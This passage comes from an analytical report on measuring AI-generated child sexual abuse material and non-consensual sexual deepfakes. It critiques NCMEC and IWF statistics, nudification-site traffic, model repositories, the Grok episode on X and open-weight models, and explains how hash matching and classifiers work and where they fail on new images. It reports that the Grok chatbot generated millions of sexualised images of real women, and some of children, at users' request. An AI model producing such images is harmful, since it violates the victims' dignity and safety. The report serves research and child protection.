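Some headlines described the reports less carefully than the index did. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) also said in its headline that the reports involved children "targeted through fake images", though many of the reports may not have. The same series had caused confusion a year earlier, when Childlight reported a 1,325% rise between 2023 and 2024 and the Christian Institute's *AI child abuse content soars over 1,300 per cent across the globe* described it as an increase in AI-generated material.

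The 2024 total of 67,000 may also have a problem, because Amazon AI Services' 30,759 reports could make up 46% of it if NCMEC included them all. Amazon's published review covers only its 2025 reports, and NCMEC still gives 67,000 for 2024. Removing Amazon from both years would leave about 36,000 reports in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, an 11-fold increase instead of the sixfold one in the published series. Correcting only the 2025 figure may therefore have made the most recent growth look too small.

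Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and material that combines real and synthetic elements. These categories would help police tell which reports involve a real child. They would not fully address Pfefferkorn's criticism, because the form would still need a way to distinguish an image made with AI from an old photograph that a company found in training data.

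### How many files are AI-generated?

NCMEC also counts the images and videos themselves. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 files from CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. This count is a better guide to the amount of AI material than the number of reports, because staff have judged what the files are. Amazon's reports could not have added to this count because they arrived without files.

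AI-generated files are still a small share of what NCMEC's staff see. They labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025. Even if they had found all 158,000 AI-generated files that year, these would have made up about 1% of that total. The IWF found a similar share among the images it recorded in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because NCMEC's 158,000 includes videos and covers three years.

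The number of files doesn't give the number of children either. NCMEC separately reports that more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. The figure includes only identified children, so the true number is probably higher.

Over the same three years, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, about one for every 14 that NCMEC's staff labelled. NCMEC presents the gap as a failure by companies to identify material from their own platforms. The gap matters because investigators use the labels to decide which reports to examine first.

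Some companies may not have known how the images were made. An AI company can check whether its own model produced a picture, but a social network may see only the file a user uploaded. NCMEC's analysts, like the IWF's, can also mistake AI images for photographs.

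## How widespread is fake sexual imagery of adults and of schoolchildren?

No hotline counts sexual fakes of adults the way the IWF counts CSAM, partly because an analyst cannot tell from a picture alone whether it shows a real adult who did not consent. Researchers therefore measure the AI models on offer, visits to nudification sites and posts on open forums instead. For schoolchildren, there are also surveys and a British service that lets under-18s report pictures of themselves.

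### Models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied two public repositories where people share image models. They used metadata such as names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and did not generate any pictures.

On one of the repositories, uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". The researchers collected all 34,439 models given that tag up to December 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular real person, though not always a famous one. More than 1,000 had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

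The finding that 96% of targets are women comes from a different part of the study. The researchers took 15,349 models from both repositories, leaving out those that hardly anyone used, and checked the names and descriptions by hand. They judged that 2,083 of the models depicted identifiable people. Going by the subjects' names, 2,008 of these depicted women, and they accounted for over 98% of the downloads.

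The study could not establish how people used these models, and a model of a real person is not necessarily meant for sexual images. Only 257 of the 2,083 had titles that pointed to sexual content, usually because the subject had appeared in pornography. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and far fewer had a tag for nudity. But the repository banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to mention that use. There were also 27 models of women for every model of a man, which suggests sexual use because satire and parody are unlikely to explain such an imbalance.

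The 15 million downloads cannot tell us how many images were made, let alone how many victims there are. One person may never use a model they download, while another may use a single file to make thousands of pictures of the same woman. Downloads are also concentrated among a few of the people depicted. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 0.3% of the total, accounted for almost a tenth of all downloads.

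The study is better evidence of supply. Uploaders added nearly 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024, though repositories have since deleted some models of this kind. A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts had uploaded all 34,439 models. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the accounts had uploaded only one each.

Counting models also gives too much weight to famous people. Training a model to depict one person requires a set of photographs, and celebrities have plenty online. Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague or classmate is more likely to use a nudification site, which needs only one photograph and leaves no public model for researchers to count.

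### Visits to nudification sites

The most widely quoted estimate of traffic to these sites comes from *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches online harms. ISD's analysts looked for sites through search engines and social media, followed links from one site to another, and checked by hand that each offered a way to sexualise an uploaded photograph. The 181 sites they found together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had more than 9 million.

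The traffic figures come from SimilarWeb, which estimates visits with a statistical model. ISD treats them as an indication of scale, not as precise counts. SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the sites, which makes the total too low. But the total appears to add up each site's visitors, in which case someone who tried three sites in a month would count three times. Some visitors will also have left without uploading anything. Others may have come for a different purpose, since the list includes face-swap and general editing tools that lacked safeguards against sexual use.

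The 40 million figure excludes phone apps and the automated accounts that offer nudification inside messaging services. ISD cites the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found that people had downloaded nudification apps more than 705 million times from the Apple and Google app stores. As with model downloads, this count is weak evidence of how many people made a fake nude.

ISD concludes that the market has grown since 2023, when the research company Graphika found that 34 providers had more than 24 million unique visitors in one month. ISD's figure of 40.1 million is two-thirds higher, but its list of sites is five times as long, and a wider search alone could account for much of the difference. ISD's earlier *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted 20.7 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025, but the number of visitors would be lower if people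 visited more than once. The three figures suggest that millions of people use these sites every month, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

The sites are also open to children. Of the 163 that ISD could reach from the UK on 1 April 2026, shortly before Britain's ban on supplying such tools became law, only two verified that users were adults. Another 61 asked users to click a button saying they were 18 or over, and the remaining 100 did not ask about age.

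### Fakes and requests on open forums

The best recent count of the images themselves covers one open message board where anonymous users ask others to make or find sexual pictures. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 80,366 posts from the board from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos, or nearly 600 a day.

The researchers counted mostly with software. For still images, they used one program to pick out the sexually explicit ones and a commercial detector to identify which of those were AI-generated, which gave 13,539. They trained another detector, on only 206 pictures, to find real photographs partly altered with AI, and this added 2,363. They checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand, found that more than 98% of the sample was AI-generated sexual content, and counted all the videos. If that rate holds, about 160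 of them don't belong in the total.

More seriously, these steps test whether an image is sexual and made with AI, but not whether it shows a real person. They would also count a picture of an invented adult, which is not NCII. Such pictures are probably a minority on a board devoted to requests about particular people.

Cui and colleagues also estimated that 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. They defined celebrities broadly, including anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform, and used an AI system to sort the images. The system matched the researchers' own labels on 88 of 100 images. If 12% of all the labels were wrong, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%, depending on which group was mislabelled more often. The system probably also counted any invented people as non-celebrities.

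The requests are stronger evidence that ordinary people are common targets. The researchers found 16,876 requests for fake sexual imagery, about three-quarters of them for images of people who were not celebrities. They could match only 23% of the requests to a result in the same thread. The true share is probably higher, because they used face recognition to find matches, and it fails when a face is unclear.

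The paper contrasts its 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier studies and describes a shift from celebrities to ordinary people. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked. Earlier work concentrated on a marketplace that accepted only celebrities as targets and on repositories where models of celebrities get the most attention. Private individuals may already have been common targets in places nobody had measured.

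The study also shows that the number of images can be much larger than the number of victims. About 10,700 of the items showed celebrities, but only 2,700 different ones, an average of four items each. The researchers did not count the other people individually, though they say that each appeared in only a few items. Most users posted anonymously, but 61 who used a consistent name posted a fifth of all the fakes, and one of them posted 780.

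Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed the same board and two other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts on the board and judged that 86.1% asked for fake sexual imagery. Cui and colleagues classed only 21% of posts as requests, but they also counted replies, many of which contain results or comments. Requesters often described their targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

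The study mainly examined what happened after two events in spring 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing non-consensual intimate imagery, and a week later one of the largest deepfake sites closed. For each of the three remaining sites, the researchers combined data from other pornographic sections to estimate how activity in the section for fakes would have developed without these events. Activity rose above the estimate on all three. The request board received about 3,300 more posts a week than expected, and the fakes section of another site about 740 more.

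This is good evidence that activity did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the two events caused the rise. On one site, the increase began in mid-March, before either event. The request board had just come back from an 11-day outage, and there were too few other sections to compare it with for the result to be statistically significant. On the third site, posts tagged as AI-generated increased, but these may show people who do not exist, and posts tagged as fakes did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also counted posts, each of which may contain many images or none.

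Specialist forums may hold only a small part of what people make. On the social network X, ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked the chatbot Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from late December and early January, and the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March after Grok's developer restricted the feature in January. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. "Sexualised" is a broader category than the explicit imagery in the forum study, but if even a small fraction of the 3 million images were explicit, they would exceed the forum's total.

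### What teenagers report in surveys

Surveys are the closest thing to a count of victims. In one by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 (about 6%) said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. The figure is reported by Kale and colleagues, three of whom work for Thorn.

Other surveys report higher percentages, but these are not rates of victimisation because the questions were broader. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high-school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A single well-known picture could account for hundreds of those answers. They also cite a finding that 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. Internet Matters, the charity that published the figure, said the teenagers had "encountered" such images, which would include seeing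 a fake of a stranger.

Surveys about sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share intimate images of the victim, have a similar problem. Kale and colleagues report that 13% of American victims in one survey said the offender had used AI to create the blackmail material. In an Australian survey of young people, 41% of victims said the material had been digitally manipulated. Digital manipulation includes ordinary photo editing, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both are shares of extortion victims, not of all young people.

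### Children who report images of themselves

In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline. They do not have to give their names, and they can report an image before it has spread. If the image meets the legal definition of CSAM, the IWF shares its hash with internet companies so that they can block copies.

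Since 2025, the form has let children indicate that they believe an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results:

| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with at least some suspected fake imagery | 397 | 420 |
| Of these, reports that IWF analysts confirmed as containing CSAM | 221 | 268 |

The rate of suspected fakes therefore slightly more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal, but the label "fake" comes from the child. That label covers AI, nudification tools, computer graphics and ordinary photo editing, so the table doesn't count AI images alone. A child may also submit several reports, so there are fewer children than reports.

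The IWF says fakes are becoming a more prominent part of Report Remove's work. In 2025 they appeared in 21% of the service's 1,894 reports, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*. Use of the service had already grown by 66% that year, and the 2026 announcement gives no total for all reports, so some of the increase in suspected fakes could come from more children using Report Remove for every kind of image.

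The children who use the service differ from the targets in the studies of adults. Boys appeared in 79% of the criminal images reported in 2025, and boys aged 14 to 17 were the service's main users. A third of the confirmed reports mentioned sexual extortion, and 98% of those came from boys. These figures combine real and fake images, so they don't show whether boys are the main targets of fakes. The IWF notes that offenders can now threaten a child who has never shared a sexual picture.

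NCMEC describes the same tactic in the United States: when a child refuses to send a nude image, the offender makes a fake one and uses it as blackmail. In other cases, a classmate makes the image.

### Why the surveys and the hotlines are so far apart

The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 1 in 17 has been a victim, that is more than 1.2 million teenagers, over 4,000 times the roughly 275 identified victims NCMEC counted in 2024 and 2025.

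Most of the gap probably comes from the steps between becoming a victim and appearing in an official count. A teenager can report in a survey a picture that classmates passed around for an afternoon and then deleted. For the same teenager to appear in NCMEC's figure, someone must report the case, the image must qualify as CSAM, and someone must identify the child. Many victims will tell nobody, or will tell a parent or school that handles the matter itself. The periods may also differ, since teenagers may describe in a survey something that happened years ago, while NCMEC's figure covers two years.

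The legal threshold explains much less. IWF analysts confirmed that 56% of the 2025 reports with suspected fakes contained CSAM, so applying the legal test cut the number of reports by a little under half.

Surveys can also overstate a rare experience. If 1% of the teenagers who were not victims misread the question or answered as a joke, they would add almost one percentage point to a result of 6%. But even if nine out of ten teenagers who reported being victims were wrong, the survey would still imply about 120,000 victims, more than 400 times NCMEC's count. Some victims will also have answered no because they don't know that the images exist.

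Publicity also affects official counts. The IWF has worked with police forces and schools to make Report Remove better known, and it says this probably contributed to the increase in reports in 2025. Survey results don't depend on whether teenagers have heard of a reporting service, but they can show a trend only if researchers ask comparable groups the same question in different years.

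## How much of this imagery comes from open-weight models?

Child-protection specialists generally believe that most AI-generated sexual abuse imagery comes from open-weight models. The IWF calls open models offenders' tool of choice. Kale and colleagues write that open-source models are behind most AI-generated abuse material and most of the models specialised for making it. ("Open-source" in this debate usually means open-weight.) Neither source gives a percentage, and Kale and colleagues cite no data for their claim, which they make in their conclusion to explain which research problems are most urgent.

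No published count breaks down AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by the model that made it. Models specialised for making CSAM are, almost by definition, built on open-weight models, because people can normally retrain a model as they like only if they have its weights. Claims about the share of images that come from open-weight models still need evidence.

People can also make images with an open-weight model without downloading it, because a nudification site may run the model on its own servers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that runs from developers who publish a model, through websites that share modified versions, to apps that anyone can use. If most nudification sites work this way, far more of the imagery comes from open-weight models than an estimate based only on people running models at home would include.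 The traffic figures for these sites don't show which models they run.

### What offenders say they use

IWF analysts read dark-web forums where offenders discuss how to make AI CSAM. They have seen users advise one another against using models that run on a company's servers, and some forums ban anyone who tries. The users say they fear that the company keeps records and could identify them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues connect this with a theory in criminology that people are more likely to offend online where they expect little oversight. There is little oversight of a model that works without an internet connection.

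The preference is believable because it has an obvious motive. But the IWF attributes it to specific dark-web communities, whose members are unusually careful and often technically skilled. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may not think about company records. The CyberTipline's 30,000 reports of attempts to generate AI CSAM in 2025 suggest that many other people don't follow the forums' advice either.

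The most concrete evidence that offenders use open-weight models is a collection of 202 models that the IWF found on a single dark-web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young athletes, while others specialised in particular kinds of abuse imagery. Offenders could hardly have built and traded these models without open weights to start from.

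The figure of 202 is a count of models, not of images or users. The IWF believes many more exist, since offenders also share them through encrypted networks its analysts cannot see. It adds that some threads for sharing models have attracted tens of thousands of views, which suggests an audience well beyond the people who train them. Hosted services leave no comparable files to count, so the collection can't show how much imagery comes from open-weight models compared with hosted services.

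### An attempt to trace adult images to models

Cui and colleagues came closest to measuring the share from open-weight models, in their study of fake sexual imagery of adults on one message board in early 2026. They used a commercial detector that recognises AI images and ranks the models most likely to have made each one. They attributed every fully synthetic image to the top-ranked model. For each video, they ran the detector on five random frames and took the majority result.

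One family of open-weight models accounted for about 42% of the images, and another open-weight model for 15%. Among the videos, one open-weight model accounted for 66.5% and another for 7.3%. If the detector was right, open-weight models made at least 58% of the images and 74% of the videos. The researchers also saw users obtain such material from general-purpose hosted services with content rules, but only in a few cases.

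However, the detector may often have named the wrong model. Cui and colleagues chose it because it had done well at telling AI images from photographs, which is a different task from identifying the model that made an image. They also left out 2,363 real photographs that had been partly altered with AI, because the detector often mistakes these for unaltered ones. Nudification tools typically produce altered photographs, so the study omits the images for which hosted services probably matter most.

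The result also depends on who appears in the images. One model in the leading family accounted for 36.4% of the images of celebrities but 18.2% of the other images. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many add-ons that people have trained and shared to depict particular celebrities.

The choice of forum matters even more. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) compared discussions on two large sites between June and November 2025. On the first, which attracts more technically skilled users, it found 156 LoRAs for making images of 141 female celebrities. On the second, it found links to 54 commercial nudification apps. Whether open-weight models or hosted apps seem to dominate therefore depends on which site is studied. The board in Cui and colleagues' study is part of the first site.

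### Why company reports cannot give the share

Company reports are biased in the opposite direction. A hosted service can report someone who tries to make CSAM even if it blocks the request, while making the same image on a home computer triggers no report. Mai and colleagues explain that for downloaded models there are only indirect signs, such as download counts, uploaders' descriptions and pictures people later share, and that people who share AI images rarely say how they made them.

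A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in one year people made 9,000 abuse images at home with open-weight models and 1,000 through hosted services. If companies reported half of the hosted images and police traced one in a thousand of the home-made ones, the records would contain 500 hosted images and nine home-made ones. Open-weight models would appear to account for less than 2% of the imagery, although they had produced 90% of it.

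The distortion grows as companies get better at detection, because they report more hosted cases even if users' behavior hasn't changed. The CyberTipline's AI categories therefore cannot be used to estimate the open-weight share, and a rise in them does not show that offenders are moving to hosted services. The IWF's observations are biased the other way, because its analysts spend time on forums that forbid hosted tools. Nobody has measured either bias, so neither source can be corrected to estimate the share.

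### Grok in January 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced far more sexualised images than researchers have counted on any of the forums. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why Grok was so easy to misuse. Previously, someone making a fake nude had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image and then post it somewhere. On X the photograph was often already there, and a single request to Grok would both generate the image and publish it as a reply.

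The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) based its estimate of 3 million sexualised images on a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million images, or 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, were probably sexualised images of women. CCDH's own figure for women was almost 2 million, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so the two estimates for women are close.

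With a sample of 20,000, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, it included anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, so it would cover the generated picture of himself in a bikini that Musk reposted. CCDH also cautioned that it had not looked at the prompts or original photographs, or established whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million is therefore not a count of NCII.

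CCDH's total is also hard to reconcile with an analysis by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January. Kamachee and colleagues, who cite her analysis, describe that figure as the peak, but CCDH's total implies a higher average of about 11,400 an hour. Oh may have used a narrower definition or seen fewer of the images.

CCDH's estimate that 23,000 of the images showed children is less certain, because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls these images CSAM, but CCDH counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, using a definition broader than the legal one. In the IWF's 2023 forum study, only 27% of the AI images assessed were criminal. Even so, if a third of the 23,000 met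 the legal test, Grok would have produced nearly as many criminal images in 11 days as the 8,029 AI images and videos that the IWF found in all of 2025.

### What the company and regulators could do

Because Grok ran on its maker's servers, the company could change it for everyone. It limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, 16 days after the launch. Requests to alter women's appearance then fell sharply, according to ISD's figures. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people.

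Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, including 51,477 in which it had made an image. They could analyse 50,041 of these and concluded that about 3%, or roughly 1,500, had produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Their software had flagged 2,643 before human checks reduced the number, which is a reason for caution about any count that relies heavily on AI.

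The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they do not show a fall. CCDH counted every image that looked sexualised, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user asked for such an image of a real person and Grok complied. Some of the worst material may also have disappeared before they could analyse it. In June, the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

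Regulators could also pursue a company. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first. In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Clubic reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated in a filing for investors that the legal risks connected with Grok amounted to more than €460 million.

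These powers work slowly. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation nine months later (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). A specific EU ban on generators of sexual deepfakes took effect only on 2 December 2026, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). The ban also covers CSAM, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

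They also work best against large, well-known companies. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often based abroad. Shultz and colleagues wanted the new ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. When someone runs such a model at home, there is no service provider for a regulator to fine.

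The Grok episode shows that sexualised images can be mass-produced without open weights. It is much less relevant to the forums where offenders trade CSAM, because their users avoid services like Grok. Open-weight models are very probably the main source of the AI CSAM on those forums. For sexualised images of adults, the share that comes from open-weight models is uncertain and can change within weeks when a popular service adds or removes a feature.

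### Open-weight video models

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten popular families of open-weight video models in autumn 2025. They searched for the models' names on a model-sharing site, on an archive of that site, and in six communities on a large discussion site, three of them devoted to sexual content. One family accounted for 40% of the hits in the sexual communities, 62% of the hits for sexual models, and 94% of the sexual videos on the sharing site.

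The 94% largely reflects the family's overall popularity among open video models, since it also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos there. The result from the discussion site is more informative, because the family's share of hits was only 16% in the non-sexual communities. The researchers used sexual content of all kinds as a stand-in for NCII, so their figures include videos of people who consented or do not exist.

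These percentages compare open-weight models only with one another, so they cannot show how much sexual video comes from hosted services. There was one comparison with a hosted service, Grok's video generator, whose makers deliberately allowed sexual content. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in the sample in November, before Grok's photo-editing feature caused a scandal.

The number of abuse videos recorded by the IWF rose from 13 to 3,443 in 2025, the year capable open-weight video models became widely available. Hosted video generators were also improving, so the timing alone doesn't show which kind of model produced the videos. But open models are the more likely source because offenders are reluctant to use hosted services. The IWF also cites an estimate that open models are only several months behind the best commercial ones, which would mean that offenders who avoid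 hosted services soon get the same capabilities.

### What open weights add

Even an exact share would not show how much harm open release causes, because people might have made some of the images by other means. In a 2024 paper on the social effects of open models, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that open release adds to what people could already do with closed models and older technology. Kale and colleagues cite the paper to support their view that AI CSAM poses an "immediate, quantifiable marginal risk". Yet Mai and colleagues report that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper how hard this risk is to measure. Researchers can't run a trial in which they give some participants a model and see who makes more illegal images.

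Image generators clearly add a large risk beyond that of photo editing. A convincing fake used to take skill and time, but a generator can produce hundreds with little of either. It is harder to say whether open weights were necessary for this change, but Kamachee and colleagues describe two releases from 2022 that offer a rough test. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted service, with sexual content filtered from the training data and checks on both prompts and images. Researchers later got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make fakes of individuals. In August, another company published the weights of a generator trained on poorly filtered web data, with a safety filter that users could easily turn off. Within months, communities had formed to make non-consensual images.

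The two generators differed in training data as well as openness, so open weights may not explain the whole contrast. Releasing the weights did make the mistake permanent, because the company that released them could not recall the downloaded copies.

AI seems to add little to the total volume of CSAM, accounting for about 1% of the abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. It mainly adds images that could not otherwise exist. Open weights matter most for new images of known victims, because an offender can train a model on abuse images at home without any company seeing them, whereas a hosted service that scans uploads might recognise the files and report the user.

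Open weights seem to make the least difference where people can already create this imagery with hosted tools, such as nudification sites. But if a site runs on an open-weight model, it depends on open release too. Without published weights, its operator would have had to train a model at great expense or find a company willing to supply one.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards on new models matter less because older models are already available to anyone who wants them. They argue that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and that even modest obstacles will deter some of them. They compare this with digital piracy, citing a study which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

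The comparison is persuasive about casual users but not about committed offenders, who already have working models and will keep them. A new release matters for them mainly if it can do something the old models can't, as the video models of 2025 could.

Open release also has benefits that counts of abuse images don't measure. Kamachee and colleagues hold careless developers responsible for much of the harm, but they do not conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good. Such models keep a few companies from controlling the technology and let outsiders study how to make it safer. For example, Mai and colleagues describe a way to recognise LoRAs specialised for CSAM from their internal workings, without generating any images, and it works only if researchers have the weights. Fontana and colleagues sorted Grok's images with an open-weight model on their own computers, so they didn't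 have to send thousands of pictures of victims to another AI company.

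## What can hash matching and classifiers find?

Companies search for CSAM automatically in two main ways. Hash matching compares a file with a list of known illegal files. A classifier estimates whether a picture that nobody has assessed before is likely to be illegal. Hash matching is usually more reliable, but it can find only what is already on the list, and image generators produce new pictures that are not on it.

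### How a hash recognises a copy

A hash is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file. With a cryptographic hash, the kind used throughout computer security, changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. It therefore reliably finds exact copies but not similar pictures, as *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's hashing programs, points out. Abuse images often change slightly as people share them, for example when a website compresses an upload.

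Investigators and companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which describe what a picture looks like. Roughly speaking, Facebook's PDQ, which anyone can use, makes one by first discarding the colour and shrinking the picture, which removes fine detail. It then expresses what remains as broad patterns of light and dark, and keeps a 16 by 16 grid of numbers giving the strength of each pattern. Finally, it replaces the larger half of the numbers with ones and the smaller half with zeros, which gives a string of 256 digits.

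Microsoft's PhotoDNA was the most widespread program of this kind for CSAM when *Do You See What I See?* (2022) reviewed the field. It begins similarly, converting the picture to greyscale and reducing it to 400 by 400 pixels. For videos, it does the same with selected frames.

A program can compare two pictures by counting the positions where their hashes differ. The strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and last positions, so the distance between them is 2. Two unrelated pictures will typically differ in about half of PDQ's 256 positions, as two series of coin tosses would. A resized or re-saved copy should differ from the original in far fewer positions.

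The company then sets a threshold, and any two pictures closer than this count as a match. If the threshold is too strict, the program misses copies that have changed a little more than usual. If it is too loose, it also matches unrelated pictures with similar layouts. These false matches add up because a service compares every upload with a list that may hold millions of hashes.

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) counted PDQ hashes as matching in its experiments if they differed in no more than 83 of their 256 positions (32.5%), which gave a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a service checking 10 million lawful pictures would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. According to the paper, the threshold in a working system would depend on how many errors its operator could accept. Amazon's deliberately over-inclusive scan of training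 data produced more than a million false positives in 2025.

A human reviewer can catch such errors before anyone is accused. Amazon has reviewers check each hash match on its photo-storage service, where it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

### Why a new image does not match

Hash matching is well suited to finding CSAM because offenders share the same pictures repeatedly. Fewer than half of the images companies attached to CyberTipline reports in 2025 were unique. Once a hotline adds a photograph's hash to its list, companies can use that hash to block copies for decades.

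A newly generated image is not on any hash list. It is also unlikely to be close to any listed image, because a perceptual hash records the arrangement of light and dark in a picture, and the generator has produced a new arrangement. This is true even if an offender trained the model on photographs of a known victim. An analyst who knows the case might recognise the child, but a perceptual hash cannot identify the person in a picture. An AI-altered version of a listed photograph may still match if most of the picture is unchanged.

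Once a hotline has listed a generated image, hash matching works as well for it as for any photograph. But matching cannot find new images until they are listed, and an analyst quoted in the IWF's *Threat of AI-generated content* (2023) said that offenders with a model of a victim can "generate as many new images of that victim as they like".

In the IWF's forum study that year, analysts spent about 28 seconds on each image. At that pace, one analyst would need almost eight hours to assess 1,000 images, and one person with a working model could make another 1,000 in that time. How much the assessment helps depends on how often people share each image again. A hash could stop most uploads of an image that passes through a hundred accounts, but it has no effect when someone generates an image, looks at it once and then generates another.

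### How an image gets onto a list

A hotline can list an image only after someone has reported or found it and an analyst has judged it illegal. The hotline then calculates the image's hash, adds it to the list and distributes the update, and each company loads it into its own system. From then on, the company can recognise the image when someone uploads it. Copies already on its servers stay there unless the company rescans its old files.

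No one seems to have published a measurement of how long this whole process takes from the moment someone makes an image. An image that stays within a private group may never reach a hash list. Amazon reports that in 2025 it took an average of 1.22 days to act on a hotline's report about material on its services. This is a late step, which begins only after the hotline has received or found the material.

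A delay of a few days matters little for a photograph that would otherwise circulate for 20 years, but much more for a fake nude that spreads through a school in an afternoon. The British service Report Remove can shorten the delay when a child reports a picture early.

Some platforms also keep hash lists of models, which they use to block uploads of files that specialise a generator for CSAM. Blocking these files could prevent far more images than listing pictures one at a time. Kale and colleagues note that these lists use cryptographic hashes, so they recognise only exact copies. Finding files to list can also require visiting dark-web sites devoted to abuse, which carries legal and psychological risks for the people who do it.

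### Classifiers for images nobody has assessed

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until it gives high scores to pictures labelled illegal and low scores to those labelled lawful. The company then chooses a score above which the system flags a picture. Unlike hash matching, a classifier can detect newly made images, and it can do so without determining whether a camera or a generator produced them, which is a separate task.

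Kale and colleagues write that accurate classifiers require data from real offending, which most organisations cannot access. A developer that cannot get usable data from a hotline, the police or its own platform could combine two detectors trained on lawful pictures, one for sexual content and one for children, and flag anything that triggers both.

A system that combines a detector of sexual images with a detector of children misses an abuse image if either detector fails. If the first finds 95% of sexual images, the second finds 90% of images of children, and their errors are independent, together they will find only 85.5% of sexual images of children. Neither detector will have been trained on such images.

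*Do You See What I See?* describes a method for classifying files without looking at the pictures, using only file paths (the names of files and the folders that contain them). It could supplement hash matching, but it depends on what people call their files.

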